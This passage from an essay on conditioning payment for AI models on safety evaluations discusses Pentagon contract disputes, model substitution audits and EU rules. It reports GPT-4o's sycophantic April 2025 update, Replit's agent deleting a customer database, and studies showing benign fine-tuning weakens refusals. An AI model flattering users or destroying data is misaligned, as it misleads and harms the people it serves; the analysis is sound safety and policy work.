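| Amazon's $35 billion | A listing or a secret event, unless Amazon chose to pay sooner | Nothing that the companies have disclosed |

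Some unpublished contracts may still make payment depend on passing a safety evaluation. Companies rarely publish private contracts, and even government ones can be hard to find. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, notes that "other transaction agreements" are exempt from disclosure on the US government's public spending website. But if such payment terms were common, some trace of them would probably have appeared in the model clauses or in lawyers' commentary on those clauses.

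### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Buyers may leave the condition out because they have not thought of it or because developers would refuse, and some may not want it. GSA's March draft would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies. The supplier would presumably have had to remove any filter that enforced those policies, though it would not have had to retrain its model. Pullin and colleagues had warned that both terms would cause trouble for contractors whose AI had built-in safeguards, and GSA dropped both in June.

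The Pentagon had a much more public dispute over the same question. When it awarded the first prototype agreement in 2025, OpenAI announced that every use had to comply with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move the companies' models onto its classified networks and had to negotiate new terms.

Anthropic refused to agree to a Pentagon contract unless it prohibited the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that in the final week of talks the Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's wording, but the company thought they would still let the department set the limits aside when it considered this necessary. Anthropic's objection was partly about enforcement, because a limit that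 the buyer can suspend on its own judgement gives no protection when the buyer most wants to cross it.

On 27 February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic's chief executive called the decision "retaliatory and punitive". A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

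There is a serious argument behind Hegseth's heated language. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but unelected private managers write a company's usage policy. A commander also has a practical reason to avoid a tool whose supplier may forbid a lawful order halfway through an operation. Khlaaf, who does not support the Pentagon's plans, told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that targeting decisions are ultimately the obligations of states, and that it is worrying to see companies make them.

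This argument is weakest where it relies on the word "lawful". The law on surveillance and autonomous weapons may permit things that many citizens would object to, and the government is usually the first to interpret that law.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon rejected Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it would keep control of its safeguards, run the models only in the cloud, and have staff with security clearances work alongside the military. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to strengthen the wording on surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The revised text in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also covers tracking Americans with commercially purchased personal data.

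It is hard to judge how firm these limits are. The Intercept reads the deal as still allowing any use the government considers legal, and the Pentagon redacted the entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract. According to DW, the Pentagon signed agreements in May for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. A developer that insists on limits can therefore lose the work to competitors that accept weaker ones.

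The dispute was about what the military could do with a model after buying it, so a safety evaluation would not have settled it. The same model, with the same test scores, can help to plan a rescue or choose a target, and the developer may not learn which. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether the US military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

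### When the buyer's test rewards fewer refusals

One document from the negotiations suggests what a military acceptance test might contain. A version of OpenAI's contract called for "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security work, that would have "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer told The Intercept that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase and OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The document is therefore fairly good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, though poor evidence of the terms OpenAI accepted.

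A refusal rate is easy to measure, so it would make a workable condition for payment. Suppose the Pentagon tests a model on 1,000 requests, 100 of which ask for help in choosing targets for airstrikes, and pays only if the model refuses no more than 10. A model that refuses all 100 would fail, but an assessor worried about the misuse of AI might fail a model for helping with even one. Both tests could be accurate, and a contract could call either one a "safety and performance evaluation". The developer would adjust its model to pass whichever test determined whether it was paid.

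Fewer refusals can be the right aim for some work. A model that won't translate an intercepted message because it mentions a bomb is useless to the people trying to find it. The Pentagon also has good reason to pay for other kinds of safety, such as preventing a model from leaking secrets or inventing facts, because those failures would harm the Pentagon itself.

The bank that ordered a customer-service assistant was in a similar position. It would lose money and customers if the assistant made unauthorised transfers, so the test that protected the bank also protected the assistant's users. A payment gate works well for outsiders when the buyer shares their loss. But the people an army watches or targets have no part in writing its acceptance test, and behaviour that would protect them may count as a fault in that test. A payment gate would then give the developer a stronger reason to remove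 that protection.

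## What changes when the product can be copied and sold to others?

A drilling contractor that goes unpaid cannot sell the hole to another oil company, because only the operator has the right to drill there. An AI developer trains a model once and can sell access to any number of customers, each adding little cost beyond the computing they use. If the model fails one buyer's evaluation, the developer can still sell access to its other customers.

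### What a withheld payment is worth

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model that will bring in $50 million a week, and one buyer will pay another $100 million if the model passes a safety evaluation. More safety work would guarantee a pass but delay the launch. Each week of delay costs $50 million, so the payment justifies at most a two-week delay. If the work only raises the chance of passing from 20 to 90 percent, it adds $70 million to the expected payment and justifies a delay of about ten days.

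Because the payment gate doesn't restrict sales to other customers, the developer can launch on schedule and sell them the unrevised model while doing the extra work for this buyer.

Even a very rich developer will do safety work for a modest payment if the work is cheap. In the earlier example, $7 million of careful work was worthwhile for a $10 million payment, however much the developer earned elsewhere. Other sales matter when the work reduces them, such as by delaying a launch or making the model less useful to other customers. If the same work also cost the developer $63 million in lost sales, the payment would have to be $100 million.

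### Public contracts beside developers' revenue

The Pentagon's prototype agreements, each worth up to $200 million, are among the largest known public contracts for AI models. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic run for two years. The table compares these contract values with revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figure comes from the filing for its planned share sale, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI gave its figure to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

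| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Average revenue per day | $185 million | $109 million |
| Time to earn the $200 million ceiling | 26 hours | 44 hours |
| Time to earn the $2 million first commitment | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |
| $100 million a year as a share of revenue | 0.15 percent | 0.25 percent |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports sales at a rate of about $50 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI's share is closer to 0.2 percent.

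The comparison overstates the cost of delay, because a developer keeps selling its older models while it delays a new one. If a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, a $200 million payment would justify a delay of about 11 days.

The Pentagon had more leverage when it signed. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $200 million every 13 days. A fixed sum in a long contract can therefore lose most of its leverage within a year if the developer grows quickly.

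Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs a government milestone payment to stay in business, so even a company that is losing money may be hard to influence this way. OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but it raised $50 billion from Amazon alone this year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

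### When the government stopped buying

When the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products in February 2026, it did much more than withhold a payment. In court filings summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*, the company said it expected to lose more than $150 million a year in Defense Department business immediately. It also feared for the rest of its public-sector revenue, which it had expected to exceed $500 million a year. At the third-quarter rate, $500 million is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

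Anthropic was more worried about its private customers. Its finance chief warned that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble. A lawyer for the company told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). In their filings, the executives made the milder claim that more than 100 customers had sent worried inquiries.

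Anthropic's revenue then grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. These figures don't prove that the ban cost the company little, since revenue might have grown faster without it. The legal fight is also unfinished. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, despite the August ruling against it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Still, if the company grew this fast after losing the whole federal government as a customer, one agency's withheld payment is unlikely to change how it trains its models.

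A failed safety evaluation might hurt a developer more than its direct cost suggests. When the government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models, some of the public sided with Anthropic. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. A developer whose model had failed a safety test could expect less sympathy. A small buyer may therefore gain more leverage from a right to publish the result than from withholding payment.

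### One version or two

Developers already sell special editions of their models to governments, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, which Biometric Update mentions in its coverage of the Pentagon agreements. These editions may be adapted to the customer's work, which is often sensible. But they also let a developer pass one buyer's evaluation without making the model safer for its other customers. A special version can also be used to remove safeguards, as it would have been under the OpenAI draft that called for "minimal refusal rates."

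Whether the developer keeps two versions depends on the cost of building and maintaining both. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), examines when companies apply strict European rules to products they sell elsewhere. One important factor is "early forking", when a company has to build the two versions differently from an early stage and then maintain both. A developer can easily switch on a filter for a single customer after the model is finished, but a change to the training may require a separate training run.

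Suppose a developer would lose $10 million a year in sales by offering other customers only the safer version. It will still sell that version to everybody if maintaining a second one costs $30 million a year, but it will keep both if the second costs $1 million. Changes to the model itself are therefore the most likely to spread to other customers, because they make a second version expensive to maintain. They are also the changes a developer is least likely to make for one small buyer.

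Siegmann and Anderljung also expect a standard to spread more easily from a large market whose customers will accept a higher price or a less capable product. A standard is therefore unlikely to spread from a single agency that accounts for a fraction of 1 percent of a developer's revenue. They think rules for various government applications are less likely to spread anyway, because those markets tend to be regional.

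A large buyer's example can also lower standards. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered the department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts and to use models without policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. As Tillipman notes, GSA soon proposed similar terms for civilian agencies, but later dropped them.

A buyer that wants its safety evaluation requirement to help others could require the developer to offer the passing version to all customers on ordinary terms. That would cost more, because the developer could no longer limit any loss of usefulness to the version it sells to one customer. At a minimum, the contract should stop the developer from using the passing result to advertise versions that weren't evaluated.

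The same model can also reach one buyer by two routes. While Anthropic had its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon, the military was using Claude on classified networks through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. Tillipman notes that in such arrangements, a separate agreement between the developer and the integrator, here Palantir, may set the terms. A payment gate in Anthropic's direct agreement would not have stopped Anthropic from earning money through Palantir.

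### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the developer's help. Meta did this with Llama 4 in April 2025, and its licence let companies use the model for free unless they had more than 700 million monthly users. Meta could not recall the copies people had downloaded, and most of those people paid it nothing, so there was no payment from them to withhold.

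Paying only after a safety evaluation is passed can still work further down the supply chain. A bank that buys an assistant built on Llama 4 can refuse to pay the integrator until the assistant passes. The integrator has more control over this model than over one it rents, because it can retrain its own copy as well as add filters. But the bank's condition has no effect on Meta, or on a criminal who downloads the same weights and trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A safety condition meant to stop such misuse has to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

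### Losses spread over many customers

Copying a model also copies its faults. Suppose a model makes a costly error once in every million tasks, and each error costs $10,000. A customer that uses it for 10,000 tasks a day will lose about $36,500 a year, and a thousand such customers will together lose about $36.5 million. If preventing the errors would cost $20 million, no single customer has reason to pay for it, although the group would gain.

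When the people harmed are not customers, even all the customers together may offer a developer too little for passing safety evaluations. The possible losses also exceed what insurance can reliably cover. Anthropic warns in its filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Copying helps the buyers in one respect. A developer can supply a safer model to 20 customers without repeating the safety work, and one assessor can test the model once for all of them. In the original example, $10 million had to depend on the result. Twenty buyers could reach that total by each making $500,000 conditional on the same evaluation.

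However, a buyer can benefit without joining. If 25 buyers sign up, any one of them can drop out and still receive the safer model. But if six drop out, only $9.5 million depends on the test result, and the developer is better off skipping the work. A shared test also misses the same faults for every buyer, so each buyer would still need its own test for the faults that matter in its application.

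Governments could solve the membership problem by buying through one office. The US General Services Administration (GSA) has an agreement with OpenAI that was due to start in October 2026 and run for 27 months. According to GSA, it covers federal, state, local and tribal governments and includes GSA's own AI terms. But buyers get a 50 percent discount, pay only for what they use, and have no minimum spend, so GSA has no large payment to hold back.

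Under earlier deals, agencies had even less money to withhold. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have Claude for $1 and Google's tools for $0.47 per agency. In September it added xAI's Grok at $0.42, so an agency that bought all three could have withheld a total of $1.89.

At those prices, the developers presumably wanted access to federal workers more than the fee. GSA's AI agreements have extended AI tools to roughly 3.5 million of them. A central office could therefore require a model to pass an evaluation before listing it, which would put the developer's future business with many agencies at stake. But this would depart from normal practice. Federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

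### Gating release instead of payment

A law or licence could forbid a developer from releasing a model until the model passes its safety evaluations. The developer in the first example would then be unable to sell to other customers while it repaired the model, so it would lose $50 million for every week it waited, regardless of what any one buyer had promised to pay.

Parts of European law work this way. The AI Act, as the European Commission first proposed it, required a conformity assessment for "high-risk" products sold in the EU, which were estimated to make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The United States planned a weaker measure than a duty to wait for permission. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), a planned executive order could have required developers to share new models with regulators before release.

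| | Gate on payment | Gate on release |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own use | Covered, with a test that fits the application | Covered, but probably with a more general test |
| Other customers | Covered only if they adopt the condition or receive the same version | Covered wherever the law applies |
| Free downloads | Not covered, because nobody pays | Covered only before the developer publishes the weights |
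| The developer's internal use | Not covered | Not covered, unless the law includes it |
| What a failure costs the developer | The withheld sum | Sales of the new model until it passes |

Paying developers only after safety evaluations are passed leaves a serious gap, because it doesn't cover models used internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't make releasing products a priority, and that others don't sell to governments. Anthropic warns in its filing that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could undermine its research or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Only a rule that applied before internal use, or during training, would address that risk.

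*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) is more hopeful about procurement. It argues that governments can demand independent evaluation and incident reporting with each large purchase, and that such demands survive changes of government better than separate AI laws do. Tillipman disagrees, because a contract binds only its parties and lacks the public debate and durability of a statute. The American evidence favours Tillipman. OpenAI announced changes to its Pentagon agreement within days of signing, and GSA rewrote its proposed clause in three months.

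A release gate gives developers a stronger incentive, but its mistakes also cost more. If a test wrongly fails 10 percent of safe models and a retest takes four weeks, a developer with $50 million a week at stake loses an average of $20 million per safe model, and customers have to wait for the models that were wrongly failed. The developer also has a stronger reason to pressure whoever makes the decision, because so much money depends on it.

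A regulator would probably focus on dangers to the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would have little reason to check whether one bank's assistant moves money without permission, so the bank would still need to make its payment to the developer conditional on its own safety evaluation.

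## What changes when the product is updated after payment?

A safety evaluation covers one version of a product at one moment. That is nearly enough for a well, which changes little between the final inspection and the handover, when acceptance ends the contractor's liability. But most customers use an AI model as a service hosted by the developer or another provider, who can change it at any time. The buyer can also change it by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and attackers can find weaknesses that nobody knew about during the evaluation.

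### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested the update and why it missed the fault.

The automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour mostly looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to be too agreeable, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company put more weight on the users' reactions and released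 the update, which it later called the wrong decision. This account is OpenAI's own, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overrules its testers.

A thorough evaluation of GPT-4o in March would not have revealed this fault. Repeating the evaluation in late April would have helped only if it included a test for sycophancy. A buyer might not have known to repeat it, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

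A contract that exempted small changes from retesting might also have let the fault through. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

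### Checking which model is answering

Even without an update, a buyer may get a different model from the one it chose if the provider sends some requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that secret substitution also invalidates tests that researchers run through the service. Some switching is ordinary product testing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how developers compare versions by sending randomly selected users to the newer one, so an assessor and a customer could be using different versions on the same day.

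Customers can sometimes use statistical tests to detect when a provider has substituted a different model. The main difficulty is that honest providers run the same model in different ways. For example, they may add standing instructions or change how randomly the model chooses words. A test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest providers, but allowing for them may cause it to miss a real substitution.

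*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method intended to distinguish changes in the provider's settings from the use of another model. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each response would be if that copy had written it. The auditor then adjusts for any shift that affects all responses, since this probably comes from the provider's settings, and counts the responses that are still very surprising. If there are more than honest settings would produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

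The researchers tested this audit on 26 honest services that offered one of two downloadable models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. Each audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in fees. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9 percent. To measure detection, the researchers mixed in responses from cheaper or older models. When these made up 10 percent of responses, the audit detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type.

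The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B when the requests resembled those of an ordinary user.

| Substitute model | Caught when it wrote 5% of responses | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 69% | 99% | 100% |
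| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A buyer that paid because one version passed would most need the method to tell that version from the one before it. But the previous release was the hardest substitute to detect, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help in the worst case.

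Other methods have done worse under the same conditions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced one such test and demonstrated it on three major services. In the newer study, an adapted version of that test never detected a 10 percent substitution when it had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

An alarm is a better reason to inspect the provider's records than to stop paying. A buyer that audited the honest service with the 6.9 percent false-alarm rate once a month would have about a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which the developers of models such as Claude and GPT do not publish. A buyer of one of those models would need an assessor that the developer trusts with a copy of the weights, or would have to rely on the developer's own records of which version it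 used.

### Further training by the buyer

A company that buys an AI model may train it further on its own documents or past conversations, a process called fine-tuning. This can weaken the model's safeguards even when the new material is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports an experiment with two downloadable models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained them on school mathematics problems, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on computer code. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers out of the models succeeded more often, and the safeguards weakened further when the training material also contained harmful examples. Both models are small and date from 2023, so newer and larger ones may keep more of their safeguards.

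*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why later training can weaken a model's safeguards. Safety training may affect mainly the first words of an answer and a small part of the model's parameters, in which case later training could easily disturb it. Filters can remove openly harmful training examples, but harmless examples that happen to weaken the safeguards are much harder to find. A clause that forbids the buyer from training on harmful material is therefore not enough to preserve the earlier evaluation result.

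The model seems to still recognise harmful requests after harmless retraining. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activity on harmful requests before and after such training. The signal associated with recognising harm hardly changed, while the one associated with compliance rose much more. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern. An assessor should therefore test how the retrained model responds to harmful requests, because it may still pass a test of whether it can identify them. The finding also suggests that the damage can be repaired. *Unforgotten Safety* tries to prevent the damage with methods developed to stop models from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones.

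A retest can reveal a large decline. The bank in the earlier example accepted an assistant that made 3 serious errors in 2,000 conversations, with 4 allowed. If the true rate was 3 in 2,000 and the bank's own training tripled it, the assistant would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing a similar test. But an unchanged assistant would also fail about 18 percent of the time by chance, so a failed retest doesn't prove that the bank's training caused the problem. To find out, the assessor would have to test the original and retrained versions side by side, with enough conversations to detect a difference in their error rates.

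### New tools and connections

A buyer can also change what a system does without touching the model. Suppose that when the assessor tested the bank's assistant, it could only answer questions, and the bank later lets it change customers' addresses. A misunderstanding that used to produce a wrong answer can now send a new bank card to a stranger. If customers ask similar questions, the earlier test still shows how often the assistant misunderstands them, but not how often it acts on a misunderstanding.

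An update to one system can also invalidate another system's test result. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Another company's system monitors patients on the ward and sounds an alarm sooner for those with a high estimated risk. If the first company improves its estimates for elderly patients, the ward system receives risk scores it hasn't been tested on, and it may raise alarms too late or too often. A rule that required a retest only when the tested product changed would not require one here, because the ward system itself is unchanged. The hospital needs to test the two systems together.

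### Attacks discovered after the test

A test of a product's resistance to attack goes out of date even if nobody changes the product, because the assessor can try only the methods known at the time. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody discovers a general way past the safeguards, the chance that they are still unbroken is about 54 percent after a year and 29 percent after two. A measured rate of ordinary errors stays accurate for longer, because a new attack doesn't affect customers who aren't trying to break the system.

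The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, requires manufacturers to test their products regularly for as long as they support them. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, repeating the same tests is not enough, and manufacturers must also review whether new threats call for different ones. An AI buyer could ask for the same thing, with a fixed set of questions to check whether the product has changed and a new set of attacks to check whether it is still secure.

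### Why freezing the tested version can be unsafe

Updates also repair faults, often within hours, which is a reason against a contract that forbids any change to the version that passed. A drilling contractor whose rig has moved to another site can't repair a leaking well that quickly.

OpenAI recognised by Sunday 27 April 2025 that something was wrong with GPT-4o. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If a contract had required a new evaluation before every change, users would have had the sycophantic version for longer. The contract could safely have allowed OpenAI to restore the previous version without a new evaluation if that version had already passed one and nobody had since found a serious fault in it. But the new instructions created a combination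 of model and instructions that no outside assessor had tested.

Waiting for a test can do more harm than releasing an untested repair. If a bank's assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day and reveals a customer's details in 1 of every 10,000, it harms 5 people a day. A three-week evaluation would mean 105 people were harmed before the developer could install the repair. If the repair had a 2 percent chance of introducing a fault that harmed 100 people a day, and the bank would notice and reverse it in three days, installing the repair at once would harm 6 people on average. The average would be 60 if the bank took a month to notice.

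Unlike delaying a repair, delaying an update that only adds features does not prolong an existing danger. A contract could therefore let the developer install urgent repairs and have them tested afterwards, but require testing before new features are installed. To stop developers from calling every update a repair, the contract could require them to name the fault and notify the buyer on the same day.

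### When the law requires a new assessment

European and American rules already deal with products that change after approval. They differ in which products they cover and which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, need a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A customer that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties. According to the EU's general guide to product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect.

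In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, then also uses it to judge its own staff for promotion and adds software that analyses applicants' videos. Those changes would probably count as substantial. It is less clear whether it would count if the vendor replaced the underlying model with a newer version that is noticeably more or less accurate. The answer depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing its plans broadly at the start. Buyers should watch for the same tactic in contracts. Changes to general-purpose systems such as chatbots are harder to judge, because there is usually no first assessment to compare them with.

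Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026, according to Schnurr. The Act's high-risk rules have been delayed by an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

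The Cyber Resilience Act uses a similar test for security. Orrick writes that a software update is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks, or affects its compliance with the Act's essential requirements. The updated product then counts as new and needs a fresh conformity assessment. Manufacturers must also address security weaknesses for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Requiring a full assessment for every security fix would discourage fixes. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which had raised this concern with the Commission, welcomed the final guidance of July 2026 for reducing that risk.

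Duties to report attacks and serious incidents began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and most of the others start on 11 December 2027. The Act covers software that customers install or otherwise run themselves. It usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely, but remote processing counts if the manufacturer provides it and an installed product needs it for one of its functions. The Act might therefore cover the hosted model behind a developer's phone app, while a model that a business reaches only over the internet would usually be exempt.

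The EU's new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025). They allow people to claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they do not require anyone to test a product again. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software, including hosted AI systems, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It considers a product to be under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

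This is almost the opposite of a driller's position after acceptance. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if they still control the product and failed to supply an update needed for safety, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains. If an update or continued learning substantially modifies an AI system, the law treats the result as a newly supplied product, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. A developer therefore risks liability both for a bad update and for failing to supply a necessary one, so it has a reason to test updates carefully but not to stop releasing them.

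The directive protects only individuals, and only against certain harms, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Somebody whose mental health suffered because of a sycophantic chatbot might have a claim. But purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves, so the directive would probably not cover either error in the bank's test.

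The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and install them, and what effect they may have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each, but it must still carry out the checks it promised. Some modifications still trigger a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

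This approach could suit an AI contract better than a general phrase such as "substantial change", because the parties would agree beforehand which changes need which tests. For example, they could agree that retraining on new conversations of the same kind requires only the original 2,000-conversation test, while a new underlying model or a new power to act requires a full evaluation. The approach works only for changes the parties can foresee. It might also have failed for GPT-4o, because the tests OpenAI had planned for its updates did not measure the fault that appeared.

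None of these rules is likely to require a new evaluation if a developer replaces the model behind a European bank's customer-service assistant. The assistant is not a medical device and probably not a high-risk system. If it runs remotely, it is usually outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the liability rules apply only after someone is harmed. To get a retest, the bank would have to require one in its contract and specify what happens to its payments if the new version fails.

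## Which payment terms would suit AI better?

If a bank pays in full as soon as an assistant passes its evaluation, it has nothing left to withhold when a later version fails. Spreading the price over the life of the service partly solves this. Drilling companies have long used similar terms, which fall between a day rate and a turnkey price.

### Zero rates and section bonuses

According to Osmundsen, Norwegian rig contracts include a zero rate, under which the contractor earns nothing if it can't supply a rig that meets the technical requirements on the agreed date. This may cost it about $400,000 a day. After a specified number of days, the operator can normally cancel the contract. The contractor doesn't have to cover the operator's other losses from the delay, which can be very large. Brandon (1991), in *Operator and Contractor Benefit from Incentive Contracts*, describes a milder version,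 in which the operator pays only a percentage of the day rate during a breakdown and while the crew restores the well to its earlier depth and condition.

The Norwegian oil company Hydro used bonuses and penalties for its service companies. It calculated them separately for each section of a well, so a contractor that did badly in one section could still earn a bonus for the others. The two sides set a benchmark for drilling speed in each section. Bonuses and penalties were both capped, with a higher cap for bonuses. If the rock was not as expected, the companies could change a benchmark, but only in writing and before work on that section began.

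Hydro estimated that the system saved 100 million kroner, of which 30 million went to the contractors. Osmundsen did not have enough contract data to test whether such bonuses made drilling faster.

An AI contract could treat each major version, or each quarter of service, as a section. The limits would protect the supplier from an unlucky test result and the buyer from a very large bonus. But Hydro also made its benchmarks more demanding every year. If a developer expects a good result to make the next target harder, it has less reason to far exceed the current one.

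### Seven alternatives to a single gate

A holdback is part of the price, which the buyer keeps for a set time after acceptance and releases only if no serious fault appears. Its main advantage is that live use provides a larger sample than testing does. An assistant that makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 conversations will probably make none in a test of 2,000, but at 50,000 conversations a day it will make about 450 in 90 days. The buyer can look for these errors by checking a random sample of conversations.

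Requiring a developer to return earlier fees after a serious incident gives it more to lose than a payment gate does, because under a gate the seller can never lose more than the payment. However, the developer may have spent the money, and its standard terms may limit what it owes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, as Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database in 2025, the chief executive promised a refund, but only as a goodwill gesture.

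A warranty is a promise to repair a fault or pay for the loss it causes. Turnkey drillers give no warranty of workmanship, but a warranty could be especially useful in AI because it can cover every customer. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers together lost $36.5 million a year to an error that would have cost $20 million to prevent. If the developer had promised to cover these losses, it would have saved money by preventing the error.

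The other options are to stop the fee while a version fails its safety evaluation, make payment for each major version depend on passing a new evaluation, or require a bond or insurance. A bond is money that the seller deposits, or that a financial company promises to pay, in case the seller breaks the contract.

| Term | When the test is unreliable | When the developer has many other customers | When the product changes later |
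|---|---|---|---|
| Holdback | Live use gives a larger sample | One buyer's money has little effect | Covers changes until the release date |
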